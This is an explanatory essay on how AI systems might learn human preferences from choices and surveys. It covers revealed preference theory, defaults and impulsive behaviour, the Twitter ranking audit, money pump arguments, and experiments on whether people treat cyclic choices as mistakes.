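In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of demand that relied only on what people buy. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson required only that the shopper never buy the second basket when they could have afforded the first, a rule economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) describes the approach as treating preferences as "nothing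 more than organizing schemes" for choices.

The weak axiom allows cycles. Someone who always follows the majority choices in the running example picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and no two of these choices contradict each other. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out cycles of any length. Real behaviour often violates this stronger axiom, including the grocery purchases Bouacida and Martin studied. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half of the participants chose in ways that don't fit standard models of rational preference.

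Defenders of revealed preference argue that people choose more carefully when they have to live with the consequences. In a survey, people can say they want to watch a serious documentary because it sounds good or because they think the researcher would approve, without having to sit through it, as they would if they chose it at home.

But consequences don't always make people more consistent. In Grether and Plott's experiment, the usual preference reversal was more common when people played for real money.

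### Sen's objection

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (Sen, 1973), the economist Amartya Sen objected that people don't always choose what they prefer. His example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both confessed. Suppose they stay silent because they feel a duty to each other. Someone who inferred their preferences from their behaviour would conclude that each wanted a longer sentence.

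Sen continued the argument in his 1977 essay *Rational fools*. If economists assume that a person's choices always serve that person's interests, then people can act against their own interests only by choosing inconsistently.

Inconsistent choices may still come from consistent preferences. In one of Sen's later examples, a dinner guest takes an apple when there is another in the bowl, but leaves the same apple when it is the last one. These choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, but the guest is only being polite. Habits and false beliefs can also lead people to choose against their preferences. A commuter may drive to work for years because they wrongly believe the train is slower.

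Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, assesses a modern reply to Sen: revealed preference theory never denied that people have motives, and only uses "preference" to describe patterns of choice. The reply is reasonable if the aim is to predict how many apples people will take. But a system that acts for a guest needs to know why the guest left the last apple, because it may have to choose for them when they are eating alone.

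### What asking adds

A question can cover options a person has never faced. If someone can't afford a house by the sea, not buying one doesn't show whether they want one, and nobody's past behaviour shows whether they would accept a treatment that doesn't exist yet. Asking also gives people time to compare the options and learn about them before they answer.

They may not use that time well. *Preferences as fairness judgments*, a review of methods for health policy, argues that it takes enormous mental effort to rank options completely, transitively and independently of context. Someone who answers a long survey in a hurry may deliberate less than someone buying a sofa.

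Learning from behaviour also requires a model of how people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers use Boltzmann rationality to model both people's actions and the comparisons they make when asked. Recommender systems often treat the item a user is most likely to engage with as the one they find most rewarding. A system that learns from surveys has to model how the question affects the answer, while one that learns from behaviour has to model habits, temptation, false beliefs and which options the person noticed. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate these from what the person wants.

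### Where choices are a poor guide to interests

In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) call the preferences that represent a person's true interests "normative preferences". They identify five factors that make these likely to differ from revealed preferences: passive choice, complexity, limited experience, marketing, and choices between present and future.

Their example of passive choice comes from four companies that changed how employees joined their retirement savings plans. When employees had to opt in, between 25% and 43% had joined after six months in the job. When the companies enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were members.

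Suppose that 40% of employees join a company's plan when they have to opt in, and 90% stay in it when they have to opt out. People who depart from the default probably prefer what they chose. If the two groups of employees are otherwise similar, about 40% want to join and 10% don't. The remaining 50% accept whichever default the company has set, so their behaviour doesn't show what they want. An IRL algorithm that ignored the default would infer that most employees dislike the plan when they have to opt in and like it when they have to opt out.

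Complexity makes people delay decisions or avoid complicated options. Beshears and colleagues report that for every ten funds added to a savings plan, participation falls by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. At two companies, offering employees a single preselected way to join raised participation by 10 to 22 percentage points, even though all the other ways remained available.

People have few chances to learn from their mistakes in decisions they rarely make. Nobody can save for retirement several times to see which amount works best, and people learn surprisingly little from what happens to others. When Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, their employees lost retirement savings invested in company shares, but workers elsewhere did little to reduce their holdings in their own employers. In surveys, workers on average rated their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified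 fund, so their investments may reflect a false belief rather than a taste for risk.

Marketing can have a similar effect. Some funds that track the same index of American shares charge about ten times as much as others, and differences in service don't explain the gap. An investor who picks an expensive fund has probably not revealed a preference for paying more.

Choices between present and future can conflict even when the person has all the facts. In an example from Beshears and colleagues, a task costs 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. The person gives everything in the future half weight. When they plan ahead, the cost and benefit are both in the future, so the task is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and they intend to do it. When the time comes, the cost is immediate and the task is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so they don't. Both decisions are revealed preferences, and we can't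 determine from behaviour alone which one a helpful system should follow.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe the same kind of conflict on online platforms. They compare a platform to a host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

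Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, taking into account that the impulsive self may keep them there. After each item, the impulsive self moves on to the next one with probability p (the content's "moreishness"), without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

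The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. A session therefore has two parts:

1. The user watches an average of 1 / (1 − q) items while the reflective self is interested, and gains v − W from each.
2. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for an average of p / (1 − p) more items, each of which costs the reflective self W.

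Adding the two parts gives

average session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

average net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish, with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5.

| Moreishness, p | Average items watched | Average net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
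| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that tries to maximise session length will raise p to 0.8, where the user gets nothing from the visit. If it raises p any further, the user suddenly quits after engagement has risen steadily.

Longer sessions can also be a good sign. With p = 0, raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 lengthens the average session from two items to five, just as raising p to 0.75 does. But raising q increases the net value to 10, while raising p reduces it to 1. The platform can't tell from the average session length which change it has made.

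Removing all moreish content can leave people worse off, because content that tempts the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose that its value on reflection, v, rises from 3 to 5 as its moreishness, p, rises from 0 to 1. The net value is then 4 at p = 0 and reaches its maximum of 5 at p = 0.5. By Kleinberg and colleagues' formula, the best level of moreishness is zero if v rises too slowly with p, although they claim that it is always above zero when the two rise together.

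The two selves can also produce a cycle. A person might prefer one video to none because one video is worth the time. After the first video they prefer another to stopping, and this continues for an hour. But if they chose in advance between an hour of videos and none, they would choose none. A learner that combined these choices would infer that the person prefers one video to none, an hour to one video, and none to an hour. The learner should work out which self made each choice before it fits a utility function or a cyclic preference to the choices.

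Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. This is a normative assumption, and it won't suit everyone. Someone who plans to work every evening but watches comedies instead may be making unreasonable plans. The model also assumes that the reflective self can accurately predict how much it will gain from a session, which is doubtful for a new app.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

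In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking matched what its users said they wanted. They recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering.

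A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each participant and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They also judged the author's emotions and reported their own.

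The table compares the algorithm's tweets with the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Users wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Users wanted to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
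| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so the mismatch is mainly about politics. Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. A ranking that increases engagement can therefore select political tweets that people say they want less.

The audit compared people's answers with the algorithm's selection. It didn't measure which of these tweets each participant would have engaged with, so it doesn't show that individual participants said one thing and did another. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

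The researchers then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry than the algorithm's timeline. It was also less partisan, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side, and less hostile, almost entirely because it had less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell and people did not see more tweets from their own side. Following stated preferences alone could reduce anger while showing people a narrower range of views.

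### Letting one source correct the other

Platforms already combine the two kinds of data. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in their rankings. They also agreed that this can make users more likely to stay with a platform. Their agreement is encouraging but is weaker evidence than a published experiment. Engagement still has far more influence on rankings, partly because survey answers are scarce.

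Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of the audit, describe two other methods. One uses passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what people say they want. The other uses people's return visits to the platform, since deciding to come back may be more reflective than deciding to keep scrolling. Habit can bring people back too, so return visits are an imperfect guide.

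A survey can be useful even if it is too small to rank content. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the two platforms with average sessions of five items would get very different answers if they asked users how satisfied they were. On the platform with p = 0 and q = 0.8, the net value is 2 per item, so longer sessions are always better. On the platform with p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, the net value averages about 2.2 after three items, 1.7 after five and −1.5 after ten. The first platform could safely keep using engagement as a guide, while the second should stop. Kleinberg and colleagues leave open how best to combine survey and engagement data.

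Surveys are most useful for correcting behaviour that was impulsive or followed a default. Behaviour is a better check on surveys when people have nothing at stake in their answers, want to make a good impression, or have made the real choice often enough to learn from it. When someone faces an unfamiliar decision with a strong default, such as joining a pension plan, both sources may be unreliable. The learner could then explain the options and require an active choice.

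### When the two sources conflict

Combining two sources can create a cycle even if each is consistent on its own. Suppose a person ranks three options A, B, C in a survey, but their behaviour implies the order C, A, B. Both sources put A above B. If the learner uses the survey to compare B with C and behaviour to compare C with A, it gets A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Adding scores avoids the cycle, but the result depends on the weights. Suppose each source's first option gets 2 points, its second gets 1 and its last gets 0. With equal weights A comes first, but C comes first if behaviour has more than two thirds of the weight. A platform may have thousands of clicks for every survey answer, so if it pools them without choosing weights, behaviour will almost entirely determine the result.

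Each source can also contain its own cycle. Suppose the sixty choices in the running example came from a survey, and the same person's behaviour showed the opposite cycle, with A chosen over B 30% of the time, B over C 45% and C over A 40%. Averaging the two sources gives 50% for every pair, so the person would appear to have no preference, although both sources contain a pattern that the learner should investigate.

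If a person's survey answers and actual choices show the same cycle, the survey's wording is less likely to be the cause. But the person could be making the same mistake in both, such as overlooking small differences in the chance of winning.

What people say and what they do can agree. In *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, people chose between combinations of milkshakes and also bid for them under the same laboratory conditions, and their bids corresponded to their choices. But the options were similar and the conditions were unusually stable, so a learner should expect less agreement between a survey about someone's ideal evening and what they watch when they are tired.

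A system that learns people's preferences should keep what they say separate from what they do, and show them where the two conflict. If someone wants to watch one video but usually watches for an hour, the system could ask beforehand how many videos they would like, pause after that number, and ask again. If they regularly choose to continue and later say they are glad they did, the original limit was probably too strict. If they regret it, the system could offer to make the limit harder to override.

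## Whether preferences ought to be transitive

A person who sees that their choices form a cycle may not want to change any of them. Methods that repair cycles are usually based on the assumption that the person would want to, because rational preferences are supposed to be transitive. The money pump is the best-known argument for this requirement.

### The department head's offers

In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) imagine a cynical department head offering Mr. S. a choice of three jobs.

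| Job | Rank | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C because one step in rank matters more to him than $500. But he prefers C to A because $1,000 outweighs two steps in rank.

1. The department head offers him B instead, for a small consideration. He prefers B to C, so he pays $25.
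2. The department head then offers him A, and he pays another $25.
3. As he walks away, the department head remembers that he would rather have C than A, and offers to arrange that too.

The story stops there, but a third payment of $25 would leave Mr. S. with his original job and $75 less, and the department head could then begin again.

Davidson and his co-authors also give an argument that doesn't involve a swindler. They define a rational choice as one where the person prefers no other option to the one chosen, and a cycle contains no such option. This argument is less persuasive, because other rules for choosing, such as Nash policies, do work in a cycle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes another rule, which rejects an option only if the person prefers some alternative both to that option and to everything that option beats. This rule allows Mr. S. to take any of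 the three jobs, but forbids him to pay $25 for A when he could have A for nothing.

### Seeing the trades coming

Anyone can lose money to a swindler who knows more than they do, so the money pump counts against Mr. S.'s preferences only if he knows about all the offers in advance. But if he does, he may be able to avoid being pumped. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, cite Frederic Schick's 1986 version of this objection.

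Suppose Mr. S. starts with A. The department head will offer to swap A for C, then C for B, and finally, for $25, B for A. Mr. S. can reason backward from the last offer, a method called backward induction. He would accept the last offer, since he prefers A minus $25 to B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with A minus $25, and he would rather keep C. So he accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends up with C without paying anything.

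Wlodek Rabinowicz responded in 2000, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, with a pump that works on people who plan ahead. If Mr. S. refuses an offer, the department head makes it again, up to three offers in total. Mr. S. can now work out by backward induction that accepting the first offer will lead to A minus $25, while refusing it will lead to B. He prefers A minus $25, so he makes all three trades even though he knows where they lead.

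A weak point of this pump is that, to judge the first offer, Mr. S. must predict what he would do after refusing it. If refusing is irrational, he has little reason to expect that he would make the next two decisions rationally after doing so.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz use the Upfront Money Pump to avoid the problem. Mr. S. again starts with A, but now trading stops as soon as he accepts an offer.

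| Offer | Result if he accepts | Result if he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First: pay $25 to keep A | A minus $25 | B, by accepting the next offer |
| Second: swap A for B | B | C, by accepting the next offer |
| Third: swap A for C | C | A |

He would take C at the third offer. Knowing this, he would take B at the second, and knowing that, he pays $25 at the first. He could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

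For this argument, Mr. S. needs to trust his later choices to be rational only if his earlier ones were. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first two offers. He would then choose rationally at the third and take C. But he prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer can't have been rational. If he reached the second offer rationally, then, he would take B. He prefers A minus $25 to B, so refusing the first offer can't have been rational either.

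The loss can be large. The department head could prepare a much longer list that repeats the three jobs many times, with each offer costing one cent more than the next. If a one-cent difference in price doesn't change Mr. S.'s preferences, he will accept the first offer, which can cost him over a million dollars.

### Sticking to a plan

Mr. S. could decide at the start to refuse every offer. The LessWrong post *Money Pump Arguments Assume Memoryless Agents* objects that the standard argument ignores this kind of planning, which philosophers call resolute choice.

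Gustafsson denies that Mr. S. can rationally keep to such a plan, because he assumes that what it is rational to do now depends only on what the person can still obtain. When the third offer arrives, keeping to the plan means turning down C, which Mr. S. prefers to A. This is a real drawback, but people often accept it. Someone who has resolved to walk past a doughnut shop isn't obviously irrational for doing so while wanting a doughnut. The Upfront Money Pump is therefore a strong argument against having cyclic preferences while being unable to keep resolutions, but a weaker one against cyclic preferences alone.

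Mr. S. might also say that keeping A after a pointless payment is a different outcome from having A at that price, and a worse one. Gustafsson replies that if people could distinguish outcomes however they liked, no choices would violate transitivity. He would treat two outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference.

That restriction is sensible, but it shifts the dispute to which concerns are rational. In regret theory, someone may be less happy to win $10 if another ticket would have paid $20. If this regret is rational, winning $10 with it and winning $10 without it are different outcomes, and the cycle disappears once we describe them that way. To show that the regret is irrational, we need an argument other than the money pump.

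### Which preference to give up

Even a successful money pump doesn't settle whether Mr. S. should change his preferences. An outsider sees that he has lost $75 and gained nothing. But by his own preferences, each $25 bought an improvement worth more than $25. Both descriptions are accurate, and he has no obvious reason to give the outsider's more weight in deciding whether to change his preferences.

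The problem can spread through a person's other preferences. Suppose someone considers a coffee exactly as good as $1 and also exactly as good as $2. Then they implicitly consider $1 as good as $2, and further swaps could make almost anything as good as anything else. They could then justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent. But slightly inconsistent people don't seem indifferent between everything, and they seem to become more consistent over time. They may have good reasons for this, but the money pump gives them one only if they already think going in circles is a waste.

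If Mr. S. wants to be coherent, he can escape the money pump by reversing any one of his three preferences. A repair rule could use the margins in his past choices to pick which one. But Mr. S. needs to decide how much salary he would give up for a higher rank, and he may not be able to work that out from a tally of his past answers.

### Small steps that add up

In the 1990s, the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argued that some cyclic preferences may be correct. Their examples involve long sequences of small trade-offs, often between how much a pain hurts and how long it lasts.

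Suppose the first option is a year of agony, and each later option is 10% less intense than the one before but lasts half as long again. Most people would say that each step makes things worse, since a slight relief doesn't compensate for so much extra time in pain. After 44 steps, the pain is about 1% as intense and lasts about 56 million years. Yet many people would choose a mild itch, however long it lasted, over a year of agony. Anyone who makes both judgments prefers each option to the next, but prefers the last to the first.

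Temkin argues that the cycle arises because different considerations matter for different pairs. Neighbouring pains are so similar in intensity that duration determines which is worse, but agony and an itch are so different that duration hardly matters. Mr. S. reasons the same way when he chooses between neighbouring jobs by rank and between the extremes by salary. If Temkin is right, an option has no fixed value to recover, and a learner that removes the cycle will delete a correct judgement.

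One reply is that nobody can imagine 56 million years. If we measure the badness of a pain by multiplying its intensity by its duration, each step makes the pain 35% worse, and the last option is about 540,000 times as bad as the first. Someone who trusts this calculation should give up their preference for the itch. But the calculation is right only if enough mild discomfort can outweigh agony, which Temkin and Rachels ask us to doubt.

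Davidson and colleagues discuss a related case, in which the person can't detect any difference in value between neighbouring options but clearly prefers one end of the sequence to the other. They say the person must accept that at least two neighbours differ in value, but need not know which two. This answer works well for steps too small to notice, such as slightly different weights of gold. It works less well for the pains, because people think every step makes things worse, and to avoid the cycle they would have to believe that at least one step doesn't.

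John Broome's reply applies to every example of this kind. He argues that "better than" is transitive because of what it means, just as "taller than" is. We don't need to survey mountains to know that if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C. Davidson and colleagues similarly list "preferred-to" with "higher-than" and "more-expensive-than" as relations that could satisfy their axioms.

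A mountain's height doesn't depend on what we compare it with, though, and Temkin denies that this is true of an option's value. Some comparisons can form a cycle, as when one football team beats a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Even if Broome is right about the word "better", people can still ask which of two options they have more reason to choose, and their answers might form a cycle.

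His reply is more useful to a learner when the person is trying to judge something that doesn't depend on their own preferences. For example, if Mr. S. wanted only to earn as much as possible, his preference for A over B would be a mistake about salaries. But he can't learn from the meaning of "better" how to weigh prestige against money for himself.

### Letting people revise their choices

Another way to find out whether a cycle is a mistake is to show it to the person who made it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, for six rules of rational choice, including transitivity.

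The experimenters first explained each rule with coloured circles standing for unspecified gambles. Participants could let the rule choose for them or make the choice themselves. If they accepted transitivity and chose one gamble over a second and the second over a third, the rule would choose the first over the third. They then made 33 choices between gambles designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing. Any of these decisions could determine their payment.

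Participants might accept a rule just because an experimenter presented it, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule. Under the opposite of transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. Only 11% of participants accepted this rule, compared with 83% for transitivity.

Of those who accepted transitivity, 43% then violated it at least once. The table shows what participants did when they saw the conflicts.

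| Response | Transitivity, 41 conflicts | Opposite rule, 22 conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 66% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule and kept their choices | 5% | 50% |
| Left the conflict in place | 17% | 23% |
| Did both, or made changes that still broke the rule | 12% | 27% |

If people had only wanted to please the experimenter, they should also have changed some choices to fit the opposite rule, but nobody did. This is good evidence that many of them considered their cycles mistakes. But the 66% comes from only 41 conflicts, so its margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Leaving a conflict in place also doesn't show that someone meant it, because they may have been tired. In a version of the experiment where making one's own choice cost $1, participants left 33% of conflicts in place at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

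In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data, accounting for the fact that many people contributed several observations. The tendency to revise more for the standard rules than for their opposites held up for only two of the six rules, transitivity and one other. Their own experiment, with 451 people, tested that other rule, so the result for transitivity still rests on the original 41 conflicts.

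Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They worried that the absurd opposite rules had made the standard ones look more attractive, and that only people who had accepted a rule had been able to revise their choices. So they removed the opposite rules and let everyone reconsider all their choices, including those that broke no rule. They also displayed the gambles so people could see what they would have won by choosing differently, which makes regret easier to anticipate.

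They counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if the person kept it and didn't endorse the rule. Nearly 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. For transitivity too, significantly more people violated the rule intentionally than by mistake.

Each design may favour its own conclusion. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had already accepted the rule, although for transitivity this left out fewer than one in five. Herweg and colleagues could have counted a violation as intentional even if the person never understood the rule, or agreed with it but preferred to make their own choices. The gambles also differed, because Herweg and colleagues chose ones where people might have a reason to break the rules, such as avoiding regret. The two results are compatible if people usually want to correct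 a cycle that comes from an oversight and keep one that comes from something they care about, but neither experiment tested this directly.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether a learner should aim to satisfy preferences at all, even coherent ones. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that a preference carries too little information to represent those values and reasons. Calling an act cruel both describes and condemns it, but a low score records only the condemnation. Similarly, Mr. S.'s choice of job A over job B leaves out his concern for prestige, which a learner would need to know to predict his choice between two other jobs.

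They also argue that some values have no common scale, so a single reward function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. For broader systems, they propose that the people affected negotiate and agree on standards suited to the system's role, such as those of a good assistant. They deny that rationality requires consistent preferences across every situation, and point out that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, since a person could consistently want terrible things.

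The best defence of preference-based methods is that they let people decide for themselves. A developer who learns from Mr. S.'s choices doesn't need a theory of how much prestige ought to matter. Someone has to set the standards for a good assistant, and if the people affected disagree about them, someone must weigh their preferences between standards. A system also makes trade-offs even if it doesn't put numbers on them. Recommending one of the three jobs implicitly sets how much salary a higher rank is worth.

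Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal gives preferences a smaller role but doesn't remove them, because a good assistant would still have to find out what Mr. S. wants. Their criticism applies most strongly to learners that treat a reward function as a complete account of someone's values, and much less to learners that use choices as evidence and ask for the reasons behind them.

### Repair, ask or leave the cycle

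A learner has good reason to repair a cycle if the person accepts transitivity for this kind of choice and says which preference was wrong. It can also repair a cycle without asking when little is at stake and the person has a clear external goal, such as winning as much money as possible. The money pump argument alone doesn't justify a repair, because it gives no reason to change one preference rather than another.

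When the decision is important, the learner should ask Mr. S. to review his three choices together. Keeping every choice should be as easy as changing one, or the question will push him towards consistency. The learner should also ask why he made each choice. He might say that prestige matters only when the salaries are close, which no ranking of the three jobs could express.

If he stands by the cycle, the learner can leave it in place and still protect him from the simplest pumps, for example by refusing to pay for anything he already has and can keep for free. In the Upfront Money Pump, it would turn down the first offer and save him $25. But if it then followed his preferences, it would swap A for B, and he would rather have paid the $25 and kept A. To keep A for free, it would also have to refuse the remaining offers, including a swap to C that he would prefer at the time. The learner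 should get his agreement to that plan before the offers begin.
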